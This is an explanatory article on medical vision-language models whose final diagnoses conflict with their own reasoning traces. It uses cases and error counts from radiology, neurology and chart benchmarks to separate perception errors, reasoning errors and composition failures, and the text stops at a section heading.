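# When a medical AI model's diagnosis contradicts its own reasoning

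## How a model goes from image and history to diagnosis, and what counts as contradicting itself

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input. In medicine, such models answer questions about scans, draft radiology reports and propose diagnoses, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. The written steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the diagnosis at the end is the conclusion. Sometimes the two conflict, as when the steps describe disease but the conclusion is that there is none, or the reverse.

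The models range from small open ones trained on medical images to general chatbots, which doctors and patients already use for diagnosis. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report a pilot survey of ten radiology trainees and practising radiologists, which found that they widely used consumer chatbots for difficult scans. They add that some patients now rely on a chatbot's reading instead of a consultation.

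### From image and notes to one sequence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model represents as lists of numbers. An image has to be converted into the same form. *Hulu-Med* (2025) presents a general medical model in which a visual encoder turns patches of the image into numerical features, and a projector converts those features into the format of text tokens. A tokenizer splits the written input into tokens, and a language model then processes the image and text together. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating chest X-ray reports, compares the converted image pieces to "visual words".

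MedGemma, Google's medical model, follows the design of Gemma 3, an open Google model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3's encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 small squares, then averages neighbouring squares until 256 visual tokens remain. Each token therefore stands for an area 56 pixels wide. CT scans need an extra step because they hold more shades of grey than one picture can show. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the developers put three brightness settings, for bone and lung, soft tissue, and brain, into the red, green and blue channels of a single image.

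The patient's history goes in as ordinary text. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a neurology test whose cases combine brain scans with health records and clinical notes. In the cases with ambiguous or conflicting evidence, the English text is about 300 tokens long, roughly as many as Gemma 3 uses for one image. Many models put the image before the text, but *MedProb* (2026), a study of what medical models represent internally, puts the text first, following Google's instructions for the Gemma 3 family.

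From there the model writes its output one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the history, the question and everything it has written so far. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. This loop produces both the reasoning trace and the diagnosis, and only the format separates them. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), for instance, uses a prompt that has the model write its steps between one pair of markers and a short answer between another.

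### Why the answer need not follow from the steps

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, write the process as a product of two probabilities. In their case the input is a chest X-ray:

P(steps, answer | input) = P(steps | input) × P(answer | input, steps)

The last factor, a probability the model learned from examples, is the only link between the steps and the answer. No rule of inference governs it, and no part of the loop compares the diagnosis with the findings. Suppose that after a trace describing over-inflated lungs, the model gives "normal" a probability of 0.1 (an invented figure). If the software samples from the probabilities, it will print the contradiction in about one run in ten. Always choosing the most likely token would avoid the contradiction in this case, but would produce it every time if "normal" were the most likely token.

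The last factor also includes the input, so the model can draw its answer directly from the image or history without using its written reasoning. Experiments are needed to determine whether the written steps affect the answer.

Training material does not necessarily help a model avoid contradicting itself. *OpenMedReason* (2026) produces reasoning traces for training in a sensible order, with observations from the image first, then their clinical interpretation, then a justification of the answer. But the prompt for the first draft gives the drafting model the correct answer and asks it to explain why that answer is correct. A model trained on such traces learns from arguments that always reach the correct answer, so it gets little practice in noticing when the steps support a different one.

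### The over-inflated chest X-ray

In August 2025, Datta and colleagues gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's new model, fifty difficult radiology images. They showed it each image alone, without a patient history, and asked for the single most specific diagnosis on one line, with no explanation. They also read the model's reasoning traces.

One of the images was an abnormal chest X-ray. GPT-5's trace listed a slender heart with a low cardiothoracic ratio (heart width divided by chest width). It also listed depressed diaphragms as a sign of hyperinflation, or over-inflated lungs. The final answer was a normal chest radiograph.

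The findings fit together because lungs that hold too much air, often trapped by diseased airways, push the diaphragms down and flatten them, and the heart then hangs longer and narrower between the lungs. The trace even named the condition that these signs indicate. A diagnosis of "emphysema" or "asthma" might still have been wrong, but it would have been compatible with the trace, whereas the model's diagnosis of "normal" contradicts it.

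GPT-5 might not have contradicted itself if it had a reason to set the finding aside. A tall, thin person who takes a deep breath can have lungs that look over-inflated on an X-ray, so a radiologist could write "large lungs, probably a deep breath, otherwise normal" without contradiction. Datta and colleagues mention no such reason in GPT-5's trace. However, their account is only a few lines long, and OpenAI's chat interface tends to show a condensed version of a model's reasoning, so an intermediate step may have been left out. They also do not count how often the pattern occurred, so the case can only serve as a clear illustration of it.

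It is also old by the standards of the field. GPT-5 scored 30% on the fifty images, against 83% for board-certified radiologists. Three months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51% through its web interface and that its reasoning was more orderly. We can't infer from the higher accuracy how often the newer models contradict themselves.

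### What counts as a self-contradiction

A self-contradiction is a conclusion that cannot be true together with an earlier step that the model has not withdrawn. Applying this strict definition requires medical knowledge. For example, a model that reports "no consolidation" and then diagnoses pneumonia has not necessarily contradicted itself, because early pneumonia can be present before an X-ray shows any consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). But "no fracture" followed by "fractured wrist" is a contradiction if both refer to the same bone.

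A conclusion can lack support without contradicting anything. *UR²-MLLM* (2026), a paper on a report-writing model, describes a chest X-ray on which the model correctly identified hyperinflated lungs and then diagnosed heart failure with fluid in the lungs. The radiologist's report did not support this diagnosis. But a patient can have hyperinflated lungs and heart failure at the same time, so the model made a bad inference without contradicting itself.

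Counts of unsupported diagnoses are therefore an imperfect measure of contradiction. On 2,047 chest X-ray studies, Zhao and colleagues measured how often a model's answer listed a disease that its reasoning had not marked as present or possible. The share was 21% for Qwen3.5-122B and just under 5% for a 241-billion-parameter InternVL model. Among smaller models that the team had trained on the task, it ranged from 0.1% to 50%. These figures combine diseases that the reasoning never mentions with diseases that it rules out, and only the latter are contradictions. They also don't cover the GPT-5 case, in which the reasoning reported the abnormality but the answer left it out.

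A model, like a doctor, may change its diagnosis. In the hardest cases that Jing and colleagues set, the model receives information over several turns and has to refine its diagnosis as it goes. A model that says "tumour" at first and "abscess" once it learns of a fever has done what it should, as long as it says that the new information changed its diagnosis. A model can also legitimately revise its reading of the same image if it does so openly. In one of the RadLE traces, Claude Opus 4.1 first took an arrow on a brain scan to point at the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain. It then wrote "Actually, looking more carefully" and described a cyst at the back of the skull. The two readings don't conflict, because the model withdrew the first.

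*Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) describes an ECG case that is harder to excuse. The model read the heart tracing correctly, diagnosed an infarction of the heart's front wall, and ruled out a posterior infarction because two signs of it were absent. When the model was then challenged with an argument for posterior infarction, but no new tracing, it reported both signs as present. This is a self-contradiction unless the model retracted its first reading, in which case it changed its mind openly but without evidence.

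A self-contradiction occurs within a single output, whereas different answers on repeated runs are a reliability problem. Each run starts afresh, so two runs can disagree even when each is coherent. Datta and colleagues ran every model three times and measured how well the scores agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance; GPT-5 averaged 0.64. Gemini 3.0 Pro later scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50 on three runs over the same cases. A reader who sees only one run cannot detect this variation.

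Telling these apart requires reading the trace. When there are many traces, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's steps or answers. In *When Models Learn to Ask Why* (2026), GPT-4o marks each pair of neighbouring steps as coherent or not. The judges in *MedAD-R1* (2026) infer which answer the written reasoning supports without seeing the image, and the researchers compare that with the answer the model gave.

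Judges make mistakes as well. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) chose fixed matching rules over a judge, because a judge could have the same incoherence they were studying. On 120 explanations that a person had labelled, the rules agreed with the labels 81% of the time and a judge agreed 83% of the time. On some 8,000 other explanations, the rules and the judge agreed with each other only about 71% of the time.

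### Right and wrong steps, right and wrong conclusions

The table cross-tabulates the steps and the conclusion. Its examples come from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the RadLE study, except the mammogram example, which comes from InternVL3-8B in the study by Nam and colleagues.

| | Conclusion right | Conclusion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps right** | Steps: a large cyst at the back of the skull, part of the cerebellum underdeveloped. Conclusion: Dandy-Walker malformation, which is correct. *Self-contradiction impossible.* | Steps: low diaphragms, over-inflated lungs. Conclusion: normal chest X-ray. ***Self-contradiction: the main subject.*** |
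| **Steps wrong** | Steps: no abnormality on the mammogram. Conclusion: the category for "needs further imaging", which is correct. ***Self-contradiction: also part of the subject.*** | Steps: many cysts in kidneys that are in fact normal. Conclusion: polycystic kidney disease. *Coherent here, and part of the subject as an error cascade; other cases in this cell do contradict themselves.* |

Two true statements cannot contradict each other, so the top left cell cannot contain a contradiction. If a model contradicts itself, something in its output is false, and a reader can know this without knowing the correct diagnosis. Checking for contradictions does not catch every error, because the steps and conclusion can agree and both be wrong, as in the kidney example.

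Nam and colleagues filled in a version of this table for four small open models. They asked each model for a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for mammograms, and a one-sentence explanation. They then checked whether the answer and the category named in the explanation were each correct. On one large screening collection, both were wrong in 56% of cases for MedGemma-4B, 83% for Lingshu-7B, 89% for InternVL3-8B and 92% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Every model gave a wrong answer with a correct explanation in less than 5% of cases.

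That figure is small partly because these models seldom gave a correct explanation for their answer to contradict. Among cases with a readable explanation, Lingshu's explanation named the right category in 16.6% and its answer was right in 12.3%. So at least 4.3 points of the 16.6, about a quarter of its correct explanations, came with a wrong answer. The same subtraction gives at least three in ten for InternVL and nearly half for Qwen. For MedGemma, the most accurate of the four on this task, the published shares imply only about one in twenty.

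These numbers don't carry over to long reasoning traces, for two reasons. First, the prompt told the models to answer first and explain afterwards, the opposite of GPT-5's order. Second, the matching rules mostly checked for a named category, so they could miss a conflict between that category and the findings in the same sentence. For example, InternVL described the breast in the table's mammogram as normal but gave category 0, which calls for more imaging, and was marked correct because 0 was the correct label. MedGemma also described the breast as normal, gave category 1, which is consistent with that finding, and was marked wrong.

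### What a reader can trust

A doctor would look for airway disease based on the findings in GPT-5's trace, but would investigate no further based on its conclusion. The findings were the better guide in that case, but the conclusion happened to be right for InternVL's mammogram, so doctors can't always trust the findings over the conclusion. The contradiction shows only that at least one of the two is false.

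Nam and colleagues point out that a clinician could plausibly act on the explanation whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. A patient is less likely than a clinician to know that over-inflated lungs are inconsistent with a normal X-ray. The model's stated confidence does not help much in choosing between its reasoning and its diagnosis. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that several leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence in RadLE 2.0, a successor test with 200 cases and 16 newer models.

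Many readers will never see the conflict. The RadLE prompt asked for the diagnosis on a single line, and anyone who read only that line of GPT-5's output would have been told that the chest X-ray was normal.

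## Telling reasoning errors from perception errors

To classify a model's mistake, an expert needs the image, the reasoning trace and the correct diagnosis. The expert checks each finding in the trace against the image. AVISIBLE finding that is missing from the trace, an invented finding or a misplaced one is a perception error. If the findings are right but the diagnosis doesn't follow from them, the mistake is a reasoning error. The two need different fixes, because a sharper image won't correct faulty reasoning and more practice in diagnosis won't help a model detect a lesion it misses.

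In practice the line is hard to draw, and researchers who have counted both kinds of error disagree about which is more common.

### RadLE's cases and error classes

Datta and colleagues built the RadLE test from cases that radiologists and trainees at several institutions sent in. Two board-certified radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. Each image had to lead to one clear diagnosis without any patient history, so the radiologists left out cases that had many plausible diagnoses or needed a second type of scan. Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees took the same test as the models. An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one half a point.

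The trainees averaged 45%, well below the radiologists' 83%. Of the models, all tested in August 2025, GPT-5 scored highest at 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29%, OpenAI's o3 at 23%, Grok-4 at 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 1%. The trainees' 45% is doubtful because an overall average can't be lower than all of its parts, and the paper's figures for trainees by type of scan and by body system all lie between 52% and 59%.

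Radiologists and cognitive psychologists classified the errors by reading the models' traces and adapting existing lists of errors human radiologists make. Their first class is perceptual errors. For example, on the X-ray where GPT-5 reported cysts in normal kidneys, it also missed a ureterocele, a ballooning of the lower end of the ureter into the bladder. On another image, it detected a cyst in the middle of the chest but failed to place it in the right atrium of the heart.

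Interpretive errors occur after the model has identified the findings. It may link a finding to the wrong disease, or settle on the first diagnosis it generates without considering others. GPT-5 made the second error in a case of Joubert's syndrome, an inherited malformation of the brainstem and cerebellum. It identified an abnormality in the pons, part of the brainstem, diagnosed a different disease of the pons from that finding alone, and wrote that no further explanation was needed.

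The class of communication errors has only one member, "findings-summary discordance", in which detailed observations contradict the final diagnosis, as with the over-inflated chest X-ray. The published account of that case doesn't show that the model had reached the right diagnosis and merely reported the wrong one, as the term "communication error" suggests. A foot scan fits the term better, because GPT-5 identified two abnormal connections between the bones but reported only one. Datta and colleagues think this was probably because the prompt demanded a single diagnosis, and they classify the case as an effect of the prompt's wording instead.

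A shoulder case shows how hard it can be to separate seeing from interpreting. The correct diagnosis was a dislocation of the acromioclavicular joint, where the collarbone meets the top of the shoulder blade. GPT-5 compared the positions of the two bones and correctly noted that the collarbone was raised, the typical sign of this injury. But it then diagnosed a posterior shoulder dislocation, in which the head of the upper arm bone slips backwards out of its socket.

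Datta and colleagues count this as an interpretive error because GPT-5 described the finding correctly but named the wrong joint. One fall can injure both joints, so the diagnosis doesn't contradict the finding. The error may also be partly perceptual. A posterior dislocation has its own signs in the position of the arm bone, and if GPT-5 identified the bone as out of place, it also misread the image. A trace shows only the findings the model wrote down, so it may not reveal such a misreading.

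Both kinds of error can also occur in one trace. In a case of appendicitis that Datta and colleagues describe in their November 2025 update, GPT-5 could not reliably locate the appendix. It wavered between two forms of intussusception (one stretch of bowel sliding into the next) and Crohn's disease, then chose one of the intussusceptions. Datta and colleagues list the poor localisation and the hasty diagnosis as separate faults, but a model that can't find the appendix has little chance of diagnosing appendicitis, even if it reasons well. Gemini 3.0 Pro found the appendix, described its swollen wall and the inflamed fat around it, ruled out five similar conditions and gave the right answer. Because both its perception and its reasoning were better, we can't tell from this comparison which one made the difference.

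Datta and colleagues write that perceptual errors, especially missed findings, were prevalent in RadLE, but they give no counts for its error classes. One of their experiments hints at the same conclusion. When they raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high, its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds and its accuracy from 25% to 26%. If hasty inference had caused most of GPT-5's errors, more time to reason should have corrected some of them. But the result would look the same if GPT-5 repeated its bad inferences at greater length.

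### Three counts of the errors

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each question shows a medical image and offers five possible answers. The prompt asked GPT-4V to describe the image, give the relevant medical knowledge, and reason step by step to an answer, each in its own section. Nine physicians, each covering one specialty, then marked every section as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the journal's explanation for reference.

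GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the physicians working without reference material. But 35.5% of its correct answers had a flaw in at least one section of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. Some of these flaws had little to do with the diagnosis, such as counting three CT images when there were two. Others were gaps in the argument. In one question about abnormal pupils, GPT-4V picked the right condition without giving a sound reason to exclude a similar-looking one.

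Misreading the image was also the most common error in a study of the same model's wrong answers. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, tested the model on questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination and practice questions for it. Their error analysis covers 150 questions with images from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical students. GPT-4V got 55 wrong. Health professionals found a misreading of the image in 42 of the 55 explanations, a reasoning error in 25 and made-up information in 10. In the paper's example of a reasoning error, GPT-4V diagnosed Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, because the patient had travelled within the last three months, although the disease usually develops 10 to 20 years after infection.

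Jing and colleagues got the opposite result on Neural-MedBench, their neurology test of 120 cases. Two neurologists read 100 random wrong responses and assigned each a main cause. They attributed 51% to reasoning, 27% to perception, 13% to invented findings and 9% to missing medical knowledge. In the typical reasoning failure, the model noted the important findings but drew the wrong conclusion from them. It might confuse old damage with new, or force several unrelated lesions into one explanation. The responses came from a study of sixteen models, including GPT-5, and Jing and colleagues don't break down the neurologists' results by model.

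An invented finding is also a wrong account of the image, so the table adds the 13% to the 27%.

| Study | Outputs examined | Labels per output | Image errors | Reasoning errors | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 169 correct answers, GPT-4V | One mark for each of three sections | 27% | 12% | Kappa 0.470 for image, 0.698 for reasoning |
| Yang and colleagues | 55 wrong answers, GPT-4V | Any number | 76% | 45% | 95% and 86% with the lead doctor |
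| Jing and colleagues | 100 wrong responses, several models | One | 40% | 51% | Kappa 0.82 |

With the invented findings included, reasoning errors in neurology exceed perception errors by 11 points instead of 24. The margin of error for that gap is about 19 points on a sample of 100, so the two kinds of error could be equally common on this test. Even so, the result is far from the 42 to 25 that Yang and colleagues found.

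### Why the counts disagree

One possible explanation is that correct and wrong answers contain different proportions of image and reasoning errors. In an invented example, a model makes 100 errors of each kind. An image error often does no harm, because the history and the answer options still point to the right diagnosis, so suppose 60 of the 100 leave the answer correct. A reasoning error affects the answer more directly, so suppose only 20 do. A researcher who reads the correct answers will find 60 image errors and 20 reasoning errors, while a colleague who reads the wrong answers will find 40 image errors and 80 reasoning errors. They will reach opposite conclusions about the model's main weakness.

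The two GPT-4V studies show a small shift of this kind. Image errors outnumber reasoning errors by 2.2 to 1 among the correct answers and by 1.7 to 1 among the wrong ones, though the questions were different. But this shift can't explain why the USMLE and neurology studies got different results, because both examined wrong answers.

The type of case probably explains more. A quiz based on one striking picture mainly tests whether the reader recognises what it shows. Jing and colleagues started from over 2,000 neurology cases, had specialists select those that required the most reasoning, and removed the ones that baseline models found easy. Even the most direct cases were hard, with senior physicians getting 40% right and GPT-5 37%. Some came from research collections on ageing and Alzheimer's disease. Distinguishing mild cognitive impairment from Alzheimer's dementia depends on how well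 the patient copes with daily life as well as on the scan, so a model can describe the MRI perfectly and still choose the wrong diagnosis.

The models also differ in age by up to two years. Newer models may make fewer perception errors than GPT-4V did, which would make reasoning errors a larger share of the total. None of the three teams ran its models on another team's questions, so nobody can separate the effect of the cases from that of the models.

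The labelling rules also affect the count of each type of error. Jin and colleagues told their physicians to mark reasoning "incorrect" if it was badly flawed and led to an incorrect conclusion, so a physician who followed the guidelines strictly could never give that mark when the answer was correct. The image section had no such condition, and it had to identify all the key visual elements to earn full marks. Both rules would push the count towards image errors. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, looked for sentences that misinterpreted the image, so they may have missed perception errors in which the model never mentioned a finding.

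Error counts also depend on the rule for how many labels each answer can have. The 55 wrong USMLE answers received 77 labels, so many had more than one. If the raters had had to choose a single main cause for each answer, as the neurologists did, the counts would have depended on how they resolved the overlaps. Assuming that every wrong answer had at least one label, they could have counted as many as 42 image errors, or only 20 image errors and 25 reasoning errors, so either type could have ranked above the other.

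Disagreement between raters is a weaker explanation. Jin and colleagues had a second set of physicians mark 34 internal medicine cases and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.470 for the image section, 0.562 for medical knowledge and 0.698 for reasoning, so the physicians agreed least about the section in which they found the most flaws. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly also found more flaws in GPT-4V's explanations (a rank correlation of 0.917). The less accurate physicians may have overlooked some flaws, in which case 35.5% is too low.

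The neurologists' kappa of 0.82 is much better. The USMLE study reports only raw agreement, which tends to be higher than kappa because it includes agreement by chance. Poor agreement makes a count less precise, but it doesn't explain why one team found mostly image errors and another mostly reasoning errors. High agreement shows only that two people applied the definitions in the same way, and both could still be wrong about what the model detected in the image.

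None of the three studies counts self-contradictions separately. The neurologists would probably have classed the over-inflated chest X-ray as a reasoning failure, along with every case in which a model merely weighed its findings badly. So such contradictions could make up most of their 51% or almost none of it.

### Perception failures that look like reasoning failures

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argue that researchers often mistake failures of perception for failures of reasoning. Their evidence comes from abstract puzzles. In the best-known kind, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. These puzzles are easy for people but hard for vision-language models, which many researchers have taken as a sign that the models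 reason poorly.

Wang and colleagues had a model describe each image separately, so that no description could reveal the puzzle's rule. A model then solved the puzzle using both the descriptions and the images. With GPT-4o in both roles, success on a set of small grid puzzles rose from 8% to 20%. On a set of puzzles about cause and effect, LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, scored 22% without descriptions, 34.5% with its own and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o on its own scored 93%. LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning in all three of its runs, so most of the gap between the two models came from perception.

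Wang and colleagues also read the traces and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. That figure depends on their choice to assign each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. If a model misreads a grid and would have guessed the wrong rule anyway, only the misreading counts.

This rule can hide reasoning errors, as the paper's own results show. On fifty of the small grid puzzles, GPT-4o made 39 perception errors and 5 reasoning errors when it worked directly from the images. With the descriptions, it made 24 perception errors and 13 reasoning errors. It made 15 fewer perception errors but got only 7 more answers right, because its reasoning errors rose by 8. Some of the puzzles it had seemed to fail because of perception were also too hard for its reasoning.

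The nearest medical equivalent is an experiment in which Yang and colleagues added AMBOSS's hints to GPT-4V's prompts. AMBOSS supplies a hint with each question, usually a short description of the image that doesn't reveal the answer. Yang and colleagues report that 22 of GPT-4V's 55 wrong answers became correct, but their accuracy figures imply a larger effect. GPT-4V got 95 of the 150 questions right without hints and 129 with them, so at least 34 answers must have changed from wrong to right. Depending on which figure is correct, the hints corrected either 40% or at least 62% of the errors.

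Even the lower figure supports Wang and colleagues' argument, because GPT-4V often had the knowledge to answer once the prompt described what the image showed. But the hints are meant to guide students towards the answer. They pick out the findings that matter, which is part of the reasoning, so using them probably exaggerates the role of perception. GPT-4V also still got at least 21 questions wrong with the hint in the prompt.

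Seeing and interpreting are also harder to separate in medical images than in puzzles. Anyone can agree that a square is green, but "consolidation" is a radiologist's interpretation of a white patch on an X-ray, and radiologists infer "hyperinflation" from the position of the diaphragms and the size of the lungs. If a model wrongly calls a white patch "fluid", whether that counts as a perception error or a reasoning error is partly a matter of convention.

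Some of the reasoning failures in neurology may be perception errors, because the neurologists had to infer what a model detected on a scan from what it wrote. A trace may list three correct findings and omit a fourth that would have ruled out the diagnosis. A rater would count this as a perception error if they noticed the omission, and as a reasoning error if they didn't. A model can also copy a correct finding from the patient's history without having detected it on the scan.

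A reasoning error can also look like a perception error. Jing and colleagues describe models that reported findings the scan did not show, such as a "midline shift" (a displacement of the brain to one side), and then based a diagnosis on them. But a model that already favours a diagnosis could produce false findings to match it, which would make those findings a result of bad inference. The order of the sentences in the trace doesn't show whether the finding or the diagnosis came first. Asking the model about each one separately gives firmer evidence than reading the trace alone.

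### Attributing errors from internal signals

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tried to avoid the problem by looking inside the models. They tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on photographs of species, celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The questions required both recognising the subject and knowing a fact about it.

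The researchers first sorted the failures by testing each model's behaviour. In one example, they showed a model a photograph of a pale tussock moth, which lives in Europe and Asia, and the model answered that it lives on the east coast of North America. They then asked whether the insect was a pale tussock moth, and the model answered yes. They counted this as recognition only if the model also rejected three wrong names. Next they repeated the original question with the moth's name in it. A model that now answered correctly had learned the fact but failed to recall it from the picture, while one that was still wrong probably hadn't learned it. To produce failures caused by poor images, they blurred and compressed photographs until the model no longer recognised the subject.

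Vo and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal values as input. The probes tried to predict each result from the values present after the model had processed the image and question but before it wrote anything. They were scored on a measure where 100 is perfect and the score for guessing depends on how common each outcome is. The best type of probe averaged 86.7 when predicting whether the model recognised the subject, against 74.5 for guessing. The best type reached 62.7 when predicting whether the model would answer correctly after recognising the subject, against 29.6 for guessing. But the probes could barely distinguish a fact the model didn't know from one it failed to recall, scoring 53.5 against 49.8 for guessing.

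So a model's internal values contain usable information about whether it has recognised what is in the image, but much less about later errors. Information about later errors would be more useful in medicine, because the hard cases are those in which the model has described the findings correctly. The sorting also has no category for reasoning errors, which are bad inferences from known facts. Beyond recognition, it covers only whether the model can recall a single fact.

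Vo and colleagues also used the predictions to choose a remedy for each question, such as repairing the image or supplying the missing fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the predictions were right, since GPT-5 carried out the remedies and much of the gain came from questions where it supplied the facts. Vo and colleagues describe their categories as the results of particular tests and warn against treating them as the true causes of the errors.

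A medical version could use the first part of the method without access to a model's internals. For the over-inflated chest X-ray, a researcher could ask GPT-5 whether the diaphragms were depressed, and also ask about findings that are not in the image to catch a model that agrees with everything. The researcher could then ask, without the image, whether a chest X-ray with depressed diaphragms is normal. The probes need the model's internal values, which OpenAI and Google do not release for GPT-5 or Gemini.

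### Results from newer models

Scores on RadLE have risen quickly. In November 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro, run three times through Google's API with a high reasoning setting, averaged 57%, nearly twice GPT-5's score. Datta and colleagues illustrate the improvement with the appendicitis case but don't count the remaining errors by type.

RadLE 2.0, the 2026 successor, instead scores diagnoses on confidence as well as correctness. The Decoder reports that models rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists earned 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, earned 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model when confidence was not counted, and came close to the radiologists.

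These scores penalise a confident wrong diagnosis equally whether the model misread the scan or drew the wrong conclusion from it. The RadLE team has said its full paper on the new test will include an error taxonomy. If newer models misread fewer images, reasoning errors may well make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes, as they did for GPT-4o on the grid puzzles once it was given descriptions.

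## When every part is right and the whole is wrong

A composition failure occurs when a model answers each part of a question correctly but gets the whole question wrong. The X-ray of over-inflated lungs may be an example, but Datta and colleagues don't report asking GPT-5 about the finding and its meaning separately. Some of the 51% of errors that Jing and colleagues attribute to reasoning may be composition failures too.

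The idea comes from research on text. In 2023, Press and colleagues showed that language models could answer all the sub-questions and still fail to combine the answers, which they called the "compositionality gap". With images, a researcher must also check that the model can identify the facts in the picture.

### Three questions about one chart

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, built a test that isolates composition failures. Suppose a bar chart shows 37 for A and 52 for B, and the question asks for their sum. The same model gets this question in three separate calls:

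1. **Read.** The model sees the chart and the question, but has to report only the two values: 37 and 52.
2. **Solve.** The model gets the question and the true values as text, without the chart, and has to answer 89.
3. **Combine.** The model sees the chart and the question and has to answer 89 without reporting the values first.

If the model succeeds at the first two tasks but fails the third, it can read the facts and has the skill to use them. To be sure of the true values, the researchers first picked values on which two separate records of a chart agreed, then wrote a question about them. They tested five small open models on the resulting 1,077 questions from 359 charts. Each question asked for a comparison, a difference or a sum.

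| Model | Read | Solve | Combine | Composition failures as a share of wrong combined answers | Combined answers wrong when reading and solving both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1% | 86.8% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 99.5% | 65.6% | 72.4% | 28.4% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5% | 94.3% | 58.0% | 65.5% | 38.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3% | 97.6% | 66.6% | 75.6% | 28.7% |
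| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2% | 98.1% | 61.6% | 56.5% | 28.8% |

The last two columns divide the same count by different totals. Qwen3.5 had 268 composition failures, which are 72.4% of its 370 wrong combined answers and 28.4% of the 944 questions on which it had both read and solved correctly.

The share of wrong answers that are composition failures can mislead, because it falls when a model misreads more images. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, Molmo read the facts correctly only 20.9% of the time. Composition failures therefore made up 17.7% of its errors, even though it failed 57.7% of the questions on which it had done both the reading and the solving correctly. The same could happen in medicine, where models often read images poorly.

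Some of the chart failures may be near misses, since the scoring required an exact match and an answer of 88 would count as wrong. But an answer about which of two bars is taller can't be nearly right, and Qwen2.5 and Molmo still failed about a quarter of the comparisons they had read and solved correctly. Bad formatting also explains little, since Molmo's failure rate only fell from 38% to 34% when the researchers accepted right answers surrounded by extra text.

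A more basic limit of the test is that the reading task tells the model to look for two particular values, which may make it read more carefully than when it also has to answer. So a composition failure shows that the model *can* read the chart, but the model may still have misread it in the combined task.

### What average scores can reveal

Many studies publish only an average score for each task, but composition failures can be estimated from these averages. Suppose a model reads 85% of images correctly and solves 95% of problems when given the correct facts (invented figures). If the two kinds of error are independent, it should do both correctly on 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%, of the questions. A score of 62% on the combined task would be 19 points lower than expected. In a test of 1,000 questions, about 190 of the 380 wrong answers would then be composition failures, provided that the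 model never reaches a right answer by luck or by another route.

The errors may not be independent. A crowded image can be harder to read and also require a harder calculation, so both errors fall on the same questions. The model could then manage both parts on as many as 85% of the questions. If the errors never coincide, it manages both on 100 − 15 − 5 = 80%. Assuming independence hardly matters in this example, because the model is nearly perfect at solving. Either way, at least 80 − 62 = 18% of all questions must be composition failures.

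In general, the share of all questions that are composition failures lies between these limits:

- **Lowest possible:** read + solve − combine − 1, or zero if that is negative
- **Highest possible:** the smallest of read, solve and 1 − combine

The figure in the example could be as high as 38%, but only if the model somehow gave the right answer to every question it could not read or solve. For weaker models, the limits are too wide to be useful. If a model reads 50% of images, solves 80% of problems and scores 40% on the combined task, composition failures could make up anywhere from none to half of all questions.

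Real averages can be nearly as uninformative. For Qwen2.5 on the charts, they show only that composition failures occurred on between 4.4% and 36.5% of questions, while matching the three answers question by question gives 14.7%. Treating reading and solving as independent is a good assumption there, since for all five models the product of the two scores is within about one point of the share of questions on which both succeeded. An unlucky overlap of reading and solving errors therefore can't explain the low combined scores.

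### Writing the facts down first

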